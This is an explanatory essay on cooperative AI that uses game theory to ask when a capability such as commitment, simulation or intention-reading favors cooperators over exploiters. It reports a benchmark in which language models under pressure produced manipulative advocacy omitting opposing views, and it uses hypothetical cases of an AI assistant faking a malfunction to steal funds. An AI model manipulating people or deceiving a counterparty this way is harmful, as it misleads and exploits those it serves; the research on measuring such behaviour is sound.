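# What it means for a capability to favor cooperators over exploiters

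## Where the question comes from and the game theory it needs

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people and organisations behind them, can reach arrangements that leave them jointly better off. People in the field often want to advance capabilities that favor cooperators over exploiters ahead of others. A capability is something an agent can do, whether or not it tends to do it. A cooperator is an agent disposed to seek mutual gain with others who will do the same. An exploiter is an agent disposed to take gains at another's expense whenever that is to its advantage.

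Suppose developers make an AI agent that buys factory parts better at reading sellers' intentions. From a few messages, it can now tell which sellers mean to deliver on time and which are desperate for cash. A buyer who wants steady business will use the skill to find reliable partners, and will close some deals that mistrust would otherwise have prevented. A buyer who wants to exploit sellers will use it to find the desperate ones. If the first buyer gains $10,000 a year from the skill and the second gains $50,000, the cooperator is better off than before but gains $40,000 a year less than the exploiter. If the sellers get the skill too, the exploiter may gain nothing, because they can recognize its intentions. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether better intention-reading favors cooperators.

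### Why a funder would pick and choose

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) outlined the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They sort the relevant capabilities into four groups: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can rely on, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. In one of their examples, a driver blocks the lane while waiting for a parked car to pull out. The driver would happily let the others past, but one of them might take the space. If the others could credibly promise not to, everyone would be better off, and nobody's preferences would have to change. Dafoe and colleagues take preferences as given throughout and leave giving an AI the right ones to alignment research.

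The abilities that help agents cooperate can also help them exploit others. A negotiator who understands a partner also knows where the partner is weak, and one who can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. An agent that learns to make others believe its honest messages has also learned most of what it needs to deceive them. Dafoe and colleagues raise these problems under the heading of coercion, which they define as trying to get something from another through threats or force.

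Such abilities are usually called dual-use. The term dates from the Cold War, when it referred to things with both civilian and military uses, and people now apply it to anything that can serve both benign and harmful ends. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, adds punishment to the list. Norms collapse if nobody can punish those who break them, but an AI system that is good at punishing could also use that skill for extortion. According to the course, essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others is dual-use. If that is right, almost none of these capabilities is purely beneficial, and at best some favor benign uses more than others do.

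A difference of degree can still be worth pursuing, because the order in which technologies arrive matters. This idea is called differential technology development, and the course illustrates it with fast cars and seat belts. A society eventually gets both, but more people die on the roads if the cars come long before the belts. The course also acknowledges that it might have been hard to see the point of seat belts before the first crashes. The idea also appears outside cooperation research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note on how an international AI project might manage risks, argues for deliberately speeding up helpful capabilities.

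It also matters who would otherwise pay for the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation remarks in *Cooperative Agents*, another unit of the course, that most people would choose an AI assistant that gets good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. Companies will therefore probably build shrewd bargainers without any charity's help. Macroscopic Ventures has committed $15 million to the Foundation, a small sum by the standards of AI development, and that much money does more good where the market would not have spent anything.

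Funders are making such choices now. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders, worth up to $10 million, for research on how large populations of AI agents behave. One priority area is stress-testing the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment. The selection criteria, in the Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, include whether a market or incentive failure makes it unlikely that commercial interests will solve the problem. That criterion determines whether a project needs charitable funding, but not whether better commitment protocols would help agents who make promises more than agents who make threats.

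### Three wordings of the criterion

Dafoe and colleagues ask which capabilities are "disproportionately useful for (pareto-improving) cooperation, as opposed to coercion". A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off. They tentatively suggest cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, because a listener who loses by a channel can stop listening to it. This only protects listeners who notice they are losing. They also suspect that multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, favor cooperation more than unilateral commitments do.

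In a 2022 seminar in the Foundation's series, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Clifton and Martin argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that "robustly" improve social welfare and not on "dangerously dual-use" ones. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence and presented early-stage work on defining and measuring it. On its website, the Foundation refers readers to the seminar and describes cooperative capabilities more fully as those that lead to "increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments". It wants progress on these to outpace progress on dual-use capabilities.

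| Source | What should increase | The contrast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues | Pareto-improving cooperation | coercion | no range in the wording |
| Clifton and Martin | social welfare | dangerously dual-use skills | "robustly" |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | social welfare | capabilities useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering others | a wide range of environments |

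A capability can satisfy one of these wordings and fail another. A skill that is ten times as useful for cooperation as for coercion does well on Dafoe and colleagues' question, but it may lower welfare in a setting full of coercers, which counts against it on the Foundation's wording. Now suppose a skill is equally useful for both, and coercion only transfers wealth. The transfers cancel out in the total and the cooperative gains remain, so welfare rises in every setting, even though the skill is not disproportionately useful for either.

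All three wordings concern the uses of a capability and its results, and none mentions cooperators or exploiters. A person could accept any row of the table without also claiming that a capability favors one kind of agent over another.

In its later material, the Foundation is more cautious and seems less sure that anyone has a usable criterion. According to the course, the question of what differential development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". In practice, researchers weigh the risks each time they choose a direction or publish, and the course advises them to consult safety-minded peers. The Foundation's funding page, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, invites research into how far differential development is possible and says that metrics separating desirable from undesirable uses would be especially valuable. In November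 2025, the Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* listed properties that might predict how agents get on with each other. Theory of mind, the ability to model what others want and how they will respond, appears on the same list as deception and coerciveness. The post makes no claim about which properties are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and where people deploy it.

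### One prisoner's dilemma

A small game makes these differences exact. Row and Column are AI agents working for two firms. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to send the other firm good data (cooperate) or junk (defect). A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, as that player judges it. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
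|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting either way, and the same is true for Column, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

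This is a mixed-motive game, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, but they disagree about who should get the 5. Dafoe and colleagues place such games in the broad middle between pure common interest and pure conflict, and believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

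Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, because both players rise from 1 to 3. Going from mutual defection to one-sided defection isn't a Pareto improvement, because the victim drops from 1 to 0. Nor is going from one-sided defection to mutual cooperation, because the defector drops from 5 to 3 even though the victim rises from 0 to 3. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome in the table is a Pareto improvement on it.

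The cells rank differently by welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. Mutual cooperation totals 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Suppose Row becomes so good at deception that Row can always defect while persuading Column to cooperate. If both players would otherwise have defected, this raises the total from 2 to 5. Column is worse off, so the change is not a Pareto improvement and does not count as cooperation under the wording of Dafoe and colleagues, though it is a large gain in welfare. If both would otherwise have cooperated, the same skill lowers the total from 6 to 5. The Foundation's phrase about a wide range of environments therefore matters, because without it deception would qualify wherever the starting outcome was bad enough.

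Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, a test from economics, falls between these two. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If payoffs can be transferred like money, the swindle also passes this test when compared with mutual defection, where each player gets 1. Row could give 2 of its 5 points to the other player, which would leave them with 3 and 2.

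Whether one-sided defection has a higher total payoff than mutual defection depends on the numbers. It does in the table above and in the version Dafoe and colleagues use, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and one-sided defection gives the defector 1.5 and the victim −0.5. But if the victim's payoff in the table is changed to −4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and one-sided defection totals 1, less than the 2 from mutual defection. Adding payoffs also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. Pareto comparisons and equilibria don't need that assumption.

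Capabilities matter because they can give players a way out of the dilemma. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then faces a choice between 3 and 1, and cooperates. Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

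With the same power to commit, Row could bind itself in a long repeated game to cooperate only every other round as long as Column cooperates in every round, and to defect forever if Column ever defects. Column averages 1.5 a round by giving in and about 1 by resisting, so Column gives in and Row averages 4. This is a threat, so it fits the definition of coercion that Dafoe and colleagues use. It is also a Pareto improvement over mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Their question contrasts Pareto-improving cooperation with coercion as if the two could not overlap, but here they do.

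### Choices still to make

To say that a capability favors cooperators over exploiters, we first have to decide who the cooperators are. They could be agents of a certain kind, or whoever performs a cooperative act, and these can be different agents. A cooperative agent who expects Column to defect will defect too, and gets 1 instead of 0. Two exploiters in a repeated game with δ above 1/2 may cooperate for years because doing so benefits them both. The *Cooperative Agents* unit describes a formal definition of what makes an agent cooperative as an ongoing area of research. Even a settled definition would leave open whose welfare counts, since agents who cooperate with each other can harm outsiders. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) says it wants to understand and "control" cooperation between AI systems, and avoids the word "encourage".

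The second choice is the baseline, the situation we compare the outcome with. Row's threat leaves Column better off than mutual defection would, but worse off than mutual cooperation, where Column would get 3. The baseline also has to specify who else has the capability. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them. If so, a case where only one player can make threats would be a poor guide to what happens when many can. For a funder, the baseline is what would have happened without the grant.

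The last term to define is benefit. It could mean absolute gain, which is how much a party's own payoff rises above the baseline, or relative gain, which is how much more one party gains than the other. When two players move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each has an absolute gain of 2 and neither has any relative gain. Benefit could also mean fewer bargaining failures, which are outcomes worse for all parties than some agreement they could have made. Mutual defection is such a failure, but one-sided defection is not, at least where side payments are impossible, because no available agreement would give the defector more than 5. If we only counted failures, then when Row successfully deceives Column and moves the pair from 1 each to 5 and 0, we would have to record one fewer failure.

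## What counts as a capability

The capability also needs an exact description, because "good at negotiating" covers too many things to test. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and the payoffs. An agent gains a capability when the game changes to give it more information, more actions, a channel for messages, a way to make binding commitments, or more computation for working out what to do, while the payoffs stay the same. To find out what the capability does, we specify the game with and without it and compare how the players fare.

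These changes overlap. A message channel gives the sender new actions and the receiver new information, and a way to bind oneself is an extra move before the game starts. Even information and action are hard to separate, because more information gives a player more strategies. Suppose Row has to say whether a coin landed heads or tails. If Row can't see the coin, there are two strategies, saying heads and saying tails. If Row can see it, there are four, including saying whatever the coin shows. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves the converse, that whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, the difference can be rewritten as those players knowing more. Computation is harder to treat this way, since the rules of chess already allow the best move, even to a player who can't find it. One fix is to count only the strategies an agent can find, so that more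 computation adds strategies.

### Having it, using it and being known to have it

An AI agent runs on code, so someone who has the code can run a copy and see what the agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) calls this simulation and studies games in which one player can simulate the other. In one of the paper's examples, the row player would rather not have this ability.

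| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with left whatever Row does, so Column plays left and Row plays down. Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. Now suppose Row can simulate Column with no loss of payoff. If Column doesn't know this, Row predicts left and plays down as before. If Column does know and expects Row to simulate, Column should play right. Row's best reply to right is up, which gives Column 2 instead of 1 and Row 1 instead of 2.

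Row could promise not to look, but Column has little reason to believe the promise, because looking carries no penalty, never does worse than playing down blindly, and does better if Column plays right. Having the ability therefore does Row no harm if it is secret, but Row loses a point when Column expects Row to use it.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that comparisons of this kind involve two different games, in which Column's knowledge about Row differs as well as Row's knowledge about Column. He put both situations inside one larger game and proved that if only one player learns more, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. This is a good reason to be careful about what causes the harm. But when researchers publish a method for predicting AI agents, everyone finds out that the method exists, so a funder often needs the comparison Neyman objected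 to.

A commitment can fail because it is secret. Suppose Row, in the prisoner's dilemma, secretly binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column, unaware of this, defects, so Row does too, and both get 1, as they would have without the commitment. *Conditional Recall* (2025) makes the general point that a commitment has value only if the other parties believe the agent will honour it.

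### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks grant applicants to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensity or disposition). *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) introduces DiffCoop-Civic, a small benchmark built to measure the two separately in language models that help people with local politics.

The benchmark has ten invented disputes, such as bike lanes against kerb parking or where to put a homeless shelter. Each comes with one side asking for help, four groups with a stake in the outcome and four facts. Two of the prompts test capability. One asks for a fair compromise, and the other asks the model to pick out the most manipulative of four strategies without writing any persuasive text. Three further prompts test what the model does for a user who wants to win:

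- Open advocacy asks for a strong two-minute statement that is frank about the best opposing concern.
- Omission pressure asks for the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less room for the opposition's concerns.
- False consensus asks the model to make it sound as if reasonable people already agree.

Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 without seeing which type of prompt had produced it. It scored manipulation, where lower is better, and dissent, where higher is better and means the answer represents opposing views accurately.

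| Model | Manipulation, open advocacy | Manipulation, omission pressure | Manipulation, false consensus | Dissent, open advocacy | Dissent, omission pressure | Refused or redirected false consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 70% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 10% |
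| Qwen 3B | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0% |

The Claude models scored at or near the maximum on the capability prompts. Across all seven models, omission pressure raised manipulation scores by an average of 1.17 points and lowered dissent scores by 1.67, compared with open advocacy. The models' abilities were the same in both conditions, and only the request differed. Claude Haiku refused or redirected the false-consensus prompt every time, so it would have looked almost perfect on that prompt alone, but it had the highest manipulation score of the seven under omission pressure. Qwen 1.5B's dissent score, by contrast, was already low under open advocacy, which looks more like a lack of skill.

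Shah and colleagues also tried a short system prompt instructing the model to identify everyone affected, represent opposing concerns accurately and steer manipulative requests towards honest alternatives. The prompt changed GPT-5.4's disposition without teaching it a new skill. Under omission pressure, the model's manipulation score fell from 2.1 to 1.3 and its dissent score rose from 3.2 to 4.4.

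The numbers are rough because there were only ten scenarios, the main judge was a Claude model, and only the Claude models took the capability tests. A keyword count, which is cruder but uses no AI judge, showed a change in the same direction, with the share of answers that mentioned all four groups falling from 83% to 41%. The open-advocacy prompt explicitly requests the best opposing concern and the omission prompt requests less of it, so part of the gap reflects a disposition to follow instructions rather than a preference for manipulation.

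*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the means, such as communication, reputation systems or commitment devices. An agent's disposition to cooperate is hard to identify even when its behaviour is easy to observe. An agent that helps a copy of itself may care about the copy, or may help only because the two share a goal. A researcher could test this by making the copy's reward come at the expense of the agent's own. The agent should keep helping if it cares about the copy and stop if it was only pursuing a shared goal. Perrault and Wilder also found that reframing the task could change current models' behaviour dramatically, so a disposition measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

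Capability and disposition can also be correlated in practice. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual incentives work against the common good. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that *CoopEval* found stronger reasoners defect more readily when the game is played only once. If that holds widely, a grant that funds better reasoning will also change how agents tend to use it.

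### A forecast that ruins an insurance deal

Stronger reasoning can leave the reasoners worse off. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section exactly ten times, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and mutual defection gives each 1. In the last round, there are no later rounds to influence, so both should defect. Then nothing they do in the ninth round can affect the tenth, so both should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Two players who can follow this argument to the end get 10 points each, while two who can't, and who simply keep cooperating, get 30 each.

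Better information can do the same kind of damage, as in a classic example from insurance. Ann and Ben are farmers. If the summer is wet, Ann earns 100 and Ben earns 0. If it is dry, the amounts are reversed. Wet and dry summers are equally likely. Both farmers are risk-averse, meaning they would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing. So in spring they agree that whoever does well will pay the other 50, which leaves each with 50 whatever the weather.

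Now suppose a perfect forecast becomes public before they sign. If it predicts a wet summer, Ann has no reason to promise Ben anything, and if it predicts a dry one, Ben has no reason to promise Ann anything. So they make no deal, and each is back to an even chance of 100 or 0. The same forecast would have done no harm if it had come a day after they signed.

To measure the loss, let each person's payoff be the square root of their income, a standard way to represent risk aversion. With insurance, each gets √50, about 7.07. Without it, each expects half of √100, which is 5. A guaranteed income of 25 also gives a payoff of 5, so each would give up to 25 of their 50 to stop the forecast from coming out early. Their total income is 100 either way, so the loss comes entirely from the risk they now bear.

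If only Ann has the forecast and Ben doesn't suspect it, Ann signs when the summer will be dry and finds an excuse not to when it will be wet. Ann then gets 50 in a dry summer and 100 in a wet one, an expected payoff of about 8.54, while Ben gets 50 or 0, about 3.54. Once Ben finds out, he refuses to sign, because he knows Ann offers only when he would have to pay. Both then have an expected payoff of 5. The skill raises Ann's expected payoff by 1.46 if it stays secret and lowers it by 2.07 if Ben knows about it.

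Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, describes a market of traders whose harvests depend on the state of the world. If the traders are risk-averse, they would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. In another example, everyone is identical, so there is no risk to share. One trader who privately learns which state is coming can raise their expected payoff from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 by speculating, and this gain comes entirely from the other traders. If everyone learns the same news, each trader's expected payoff stays at 9.54.

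These results hold when people only trade what they already have. If they can also decide what to produce, public news lets them plant the right crop, and Hirshleifer accepts that this gain could outweigh the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together. In its model, news helps people protect themselves against shocks but shrinks the market where they could have shared the risk. The paper derives conditions under which the second effect is larger, so even free, accurate public information does harm.

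### When more information is safe

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) point out in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* that someone deciding alone can't lose from information, because they can always ignore it. When other people are involved, whether information can hurt them depends on how far everyone's interests agree.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information never lowers its holder's equilibrium payoff. The holder can still play the old strategy, which guarantees the old payoff whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows about the information. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, studied repeated zero-sum games in which one player receives a signal. They showed that one source of signals is at least as good as another in every such game exactly when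 it is more informative, meaning that someone could reproduce the second source by adding noise to the first. In these games we can therefore rank players' skill at getting information without looking at the payoffs.

If the players' interests coincide, more information need not hurt anyone. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001) considered games with a single Pareto-optimal combination of payoffs, one that is best for every player. They proved that this combination is an equilibrium when the players have the information, and that no equilibrium with less information gives anyone more. The guarantee covers only the best equilibrium, so players could still settle on a worse one out of habit or mutual suspicion.

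The guarantee fails once the players disagree about which Pareto-optimal outcome they want, as they usually do in mixed-motive games. Bassan and colleagues show how to construct, for any range of possible payoffs with more than one Pareto-optimal point, a game in which some player has a better equilibrium with less information than any available with more. Information plainly doesn't do harm in every mixed-motive game, and their result doesn't imply that it does. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to a general result, proving that almost any game can be changed slightly so that a player has more information and a lower payoff, unless the possible changes are restricted.

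So a funder who knows only that a tool makes agents better informed can't tell whether it will help them.

### What simulation does to a game

The work on simulation shows most clearly how much a capability's effect depends on the game. In the main example of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 in the bank earning nothing. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant that would make a $50,000 profit, to be split evenly. But Bobble could tell the assistant to fake a malfunction and keep the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so nobody earns anything.

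Now suppose Bobble shares the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant. In a new equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. These rates leave each side indifferent between its two options. Blind trust costs Alice an expected $7,000 (7% of $100,000), the same as the programmer. Cheating earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as honesty. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

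If the programmer's price drops to $1,000, Bobble cheats only 1% of the time and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750, but she still simulates five times in six. Alice gains more because Bobble cheats less, so measuring the capability by how often she uses it would miss the effect of the lower price.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this generalizes. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, then cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium of the original game (apart from a technical condition about ties). But the old equilibrium, in which Alice expects Bobble to cheat and so walks away without simulating, can still exist.

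In zero-sum games, simulation can only help the simulator and hurt the other player. In other games it can hurt both. Suppose one player proposes a startup that would earn each of them 100, and the partner will keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, a thief has to guess among 456,976 passwords and will almost certainly go to jail, so the startup goes ahead. If simulation takes few resources, the first player can use it to learn the password and steal the money. The partner expects this and turns the proposal down, so both lose what the startup would have earned them.

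Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining which kind of game we are in is co-NP-hard in general, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the games get larger. If a game's payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences and simulation requires few enough resources, the time needed to find every equilibrium grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table. For a real negotiation, someone would first have to write that table down.

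All of this assumes that the simulation is perfect, that only one side can simulate the other, that the agent can't tell a simulation from the real thing, and that its owner hasn't handed over fake code.

### How fine the description has to be

"Can predict other agents" is still too coarse a description of a capability. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a slightly weaker ability. An AI agent might choose using random numbers that nobody else can predict, so a simulator learns the odds of each action but not which action the agent will take.

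In one version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each make $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 if it defects. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot, which shows her how likely it is to cooperate but not which action it will take. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after seeing the odds. For the same reason, he would keep lowering the probability to about 83%, where Alice only just breaks even by trusting the robot. She then can't earn back the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away. If Alice could predict the robot's exact action, both would profit.

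A small change to the game makes the weaker ability useful. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, with less to gain and less to lose. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches to partial trust and Bob earns less, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. Both make a profit if simulation costs little enough. The weaker ability can even be the better one when cooperation depends on privacy. A would-be thief who learns only that a password is random has learned nothing useful, so the startup can go ahead.

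The word "commitment" covers abilities that differ even more. Suppose Row can bind itself unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma before Column chooses. If Row commits to cooperate, Column defects and gets 5, and Row gets 0. If Row commits to defect, Column defects and both get 1, as they would have anyway. So the ability is useless here, although in the game of chicken a driver who commits to going straight can force the other to swerve. The conditional commitment from the previous section, to cooperate if and only if Column does, solves the dilemma. Because Row's choice then has to depend on Column's, willpower isn't enough. Row also needs some way to observe or predict what Column does, or a device that carries out the promise for both of them.

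Even "conditional commitment" isn't specific enough, because the outcome depends on whether a player can commit to odds. Suppose Row commits to cooperating 40% of the time if Column cooperates, and to defecting if Column defects. Column expects 1.2 from cooperating (40% of 3) and 1 from defecting, so Column cooperates, and Row expects 4.2. Without odds, the best Row can do is promise to cooperate if Column does and defect otherwise, which gives each player 3. Allowing odds therefore makes the split uneven and lowers the total from 6 to 5.4.

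How an agent checks the condition also matters. In one approach, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes early versions that cooperated only if the two programs were identical. Two programs from different companies, both designed to cooperate, would defect against each other if their code differed by a single comma. Later versions cooperate when they can prove that the other program will reciprocate, which doesn't require identical code, but they can still be exploited in some cases.

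Programmers found this hard to do. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the top finishers in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other ignored their opponents' code. Language models may make it easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents write Python programs that read and adapt to each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* instead has a language model interpret strategies written in ordinary prose. Prose lets two agents recognize similar conditions even when they are worded differently, but it presumably also makes it easier for a dishonest agent to write a strategy that only sounds cooperative.

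A workable rule is to describe a capability in enough detail to write down the new game. That means stating what the agent can now learn or do, what it must give up to do so, and what the other players know about the capability. If two abilities fit the same description but one helps cooperators and the other helps exploiters, the description is too coarse to determine which group the capability favors. Sometimes even a complete description leaves more than one equilibrium, as with Alice and Bobble, and then the answer also depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

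A description can also be too specific. "The ability to make fair promises to honest partners" favors cooperators only because the words "fair" and "honest" exclude every other use. A developer could perhaps build a commitment device without the setting for odds, but probably not one that works only for people with good intentions. For a funder, the useful description is therefore the most specific one at which somebody could build one version of the capability without also building the other.

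## Cooperators and exploiters as kinds of agent

Read literally, the phrase compares two kinds of agent, distinguished by their dispositions. On this agent reading, a capability favors cooperators over exploiters if giving it to a population raises the cooperators' payoffs more than the exploiters', with each agent's disposition held fixed.

Sorting agents into cooperators and exploiters is complicated because cooperators come in two kinds. Unconditional cooperators cooperate with everyone, while conditional cooperators cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate in return. A tool for spotting exploiters is very useful to a conditional cooperator but of no direct use to an unconditional one, which would cooperate with the exploiter anyway.

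### Four programs that can read each other

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* article describes work by Peter Danielson, a philosopher who treats agents as computer programs that can read and run one another. Four such programs are enough to show the problem:

- The unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- The unconditional defector always defects.
- The constrained maximizer cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects.
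- The reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if its partner would otherwise defect. It defects against a partner who would cooperate regardless.

The table shows what each program gets in the prisoner's dilemma used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). The averages are for a population with equal numbers of all four programs. When the code is hidden, the two conditional programs can't check their conditions, so they defect.

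| Program | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against constrained maximizer | Against reciprocal cooperator | Average, code readable | Average, code hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

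The reciprocal cooperator gains the most from readable code, a full point. Despite its name, it fits the definition of an exploiter, because it takes gains at another's expense whenever that raises its score. It cooperates with the other conditional programs only because they would detect its defection. If we count it as a cooperator, all the gains go to cooperators, since the unconditional defector gains nothing, but if we count it as an exploiter, an exploiter gains the most.

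The unconditional cooperator gains 0.75 without reading anyone's code, because the constrained maximizers stop defecting against it. The constrained maximizers gain less, 0.5. The reciprocal cooperator leads only because it can exploit the unconditional cooperators. Without them, it and the constrained maximizer both average 2.33.

In practice, unlike in the table, two programs that each wait to see what the other would do can loop forever, so Danielson had to build approximations of the two conditional programs that cooperate with their own copies.

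### Gauthier's calculation

The constrained maximizer comes from the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier wanted to answer the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain more by breaking it. He compared two dispositions: a straightforward maximizer always does what is best for itself at the time, while a constrained maximizer keeps to fair and mutually beneficial arrangements with others who will do the same. He argued that constrained maximizers can expect to do better, provided there are enough of them and they can recognize each other well enough.

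An earlier, simpler version of Gauthier's argument held that a constrained maximizer must do better than a straightforward maximizer because only the constrained maximizer has some chance of entering into an agreement and carrying it out. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this argument fails because the chance of cooperating has to be large enough to make up for the times when someone exploits the constrained maximizer.

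The 1986 version takes those losses into account. People are neither transparent nor opaque but translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are disposed to do. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out the calculation, which has three quantities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
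- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer will fail to recognize it and cooperate, while the straightforward maximizer defects.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Agents meet at random, and both defect and get 1 unless they cooperate or one exploits the other. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r. They then cooperate with probability p and each get 3 instead of 1, which adds 2rp to a constrained maximizer's expected payoff. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r and is then exploited with probability q, getting 0 instead of 1. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximizer meets a constrained maximizer with probability r and then exploits it with probability q, getting 5 instead of 1, so its expected payoff is 1 + 4rq.

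The constrained maximizer does better if 2rp − (1 − r)q > 4rq. Dividing by 2rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

When half the population are constrained maximizers, p has to be more than 2.5 times q. If nobody could recognize anybody, everyone would defect and get 1, so this is also the condition for the ability to recognize others to be worth more to constrained maximizers than to straightforward ones. (Improving an ability that agents already have is a separate calculation, since p and q may both move.)

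Now keep the ability fixed at p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, and change only who is in the population.

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 1% | 51.5 | 0.82 | 1.01 |

So the same skill at reading people favors cooperators when they are common but favors exploiters when cooperators are rare. When constrained maximizers are less than 20% of the population, they meet each other too rarely to offset what they lose to exploiters. At 10%, they would be better off if nobody could recognize anyone.

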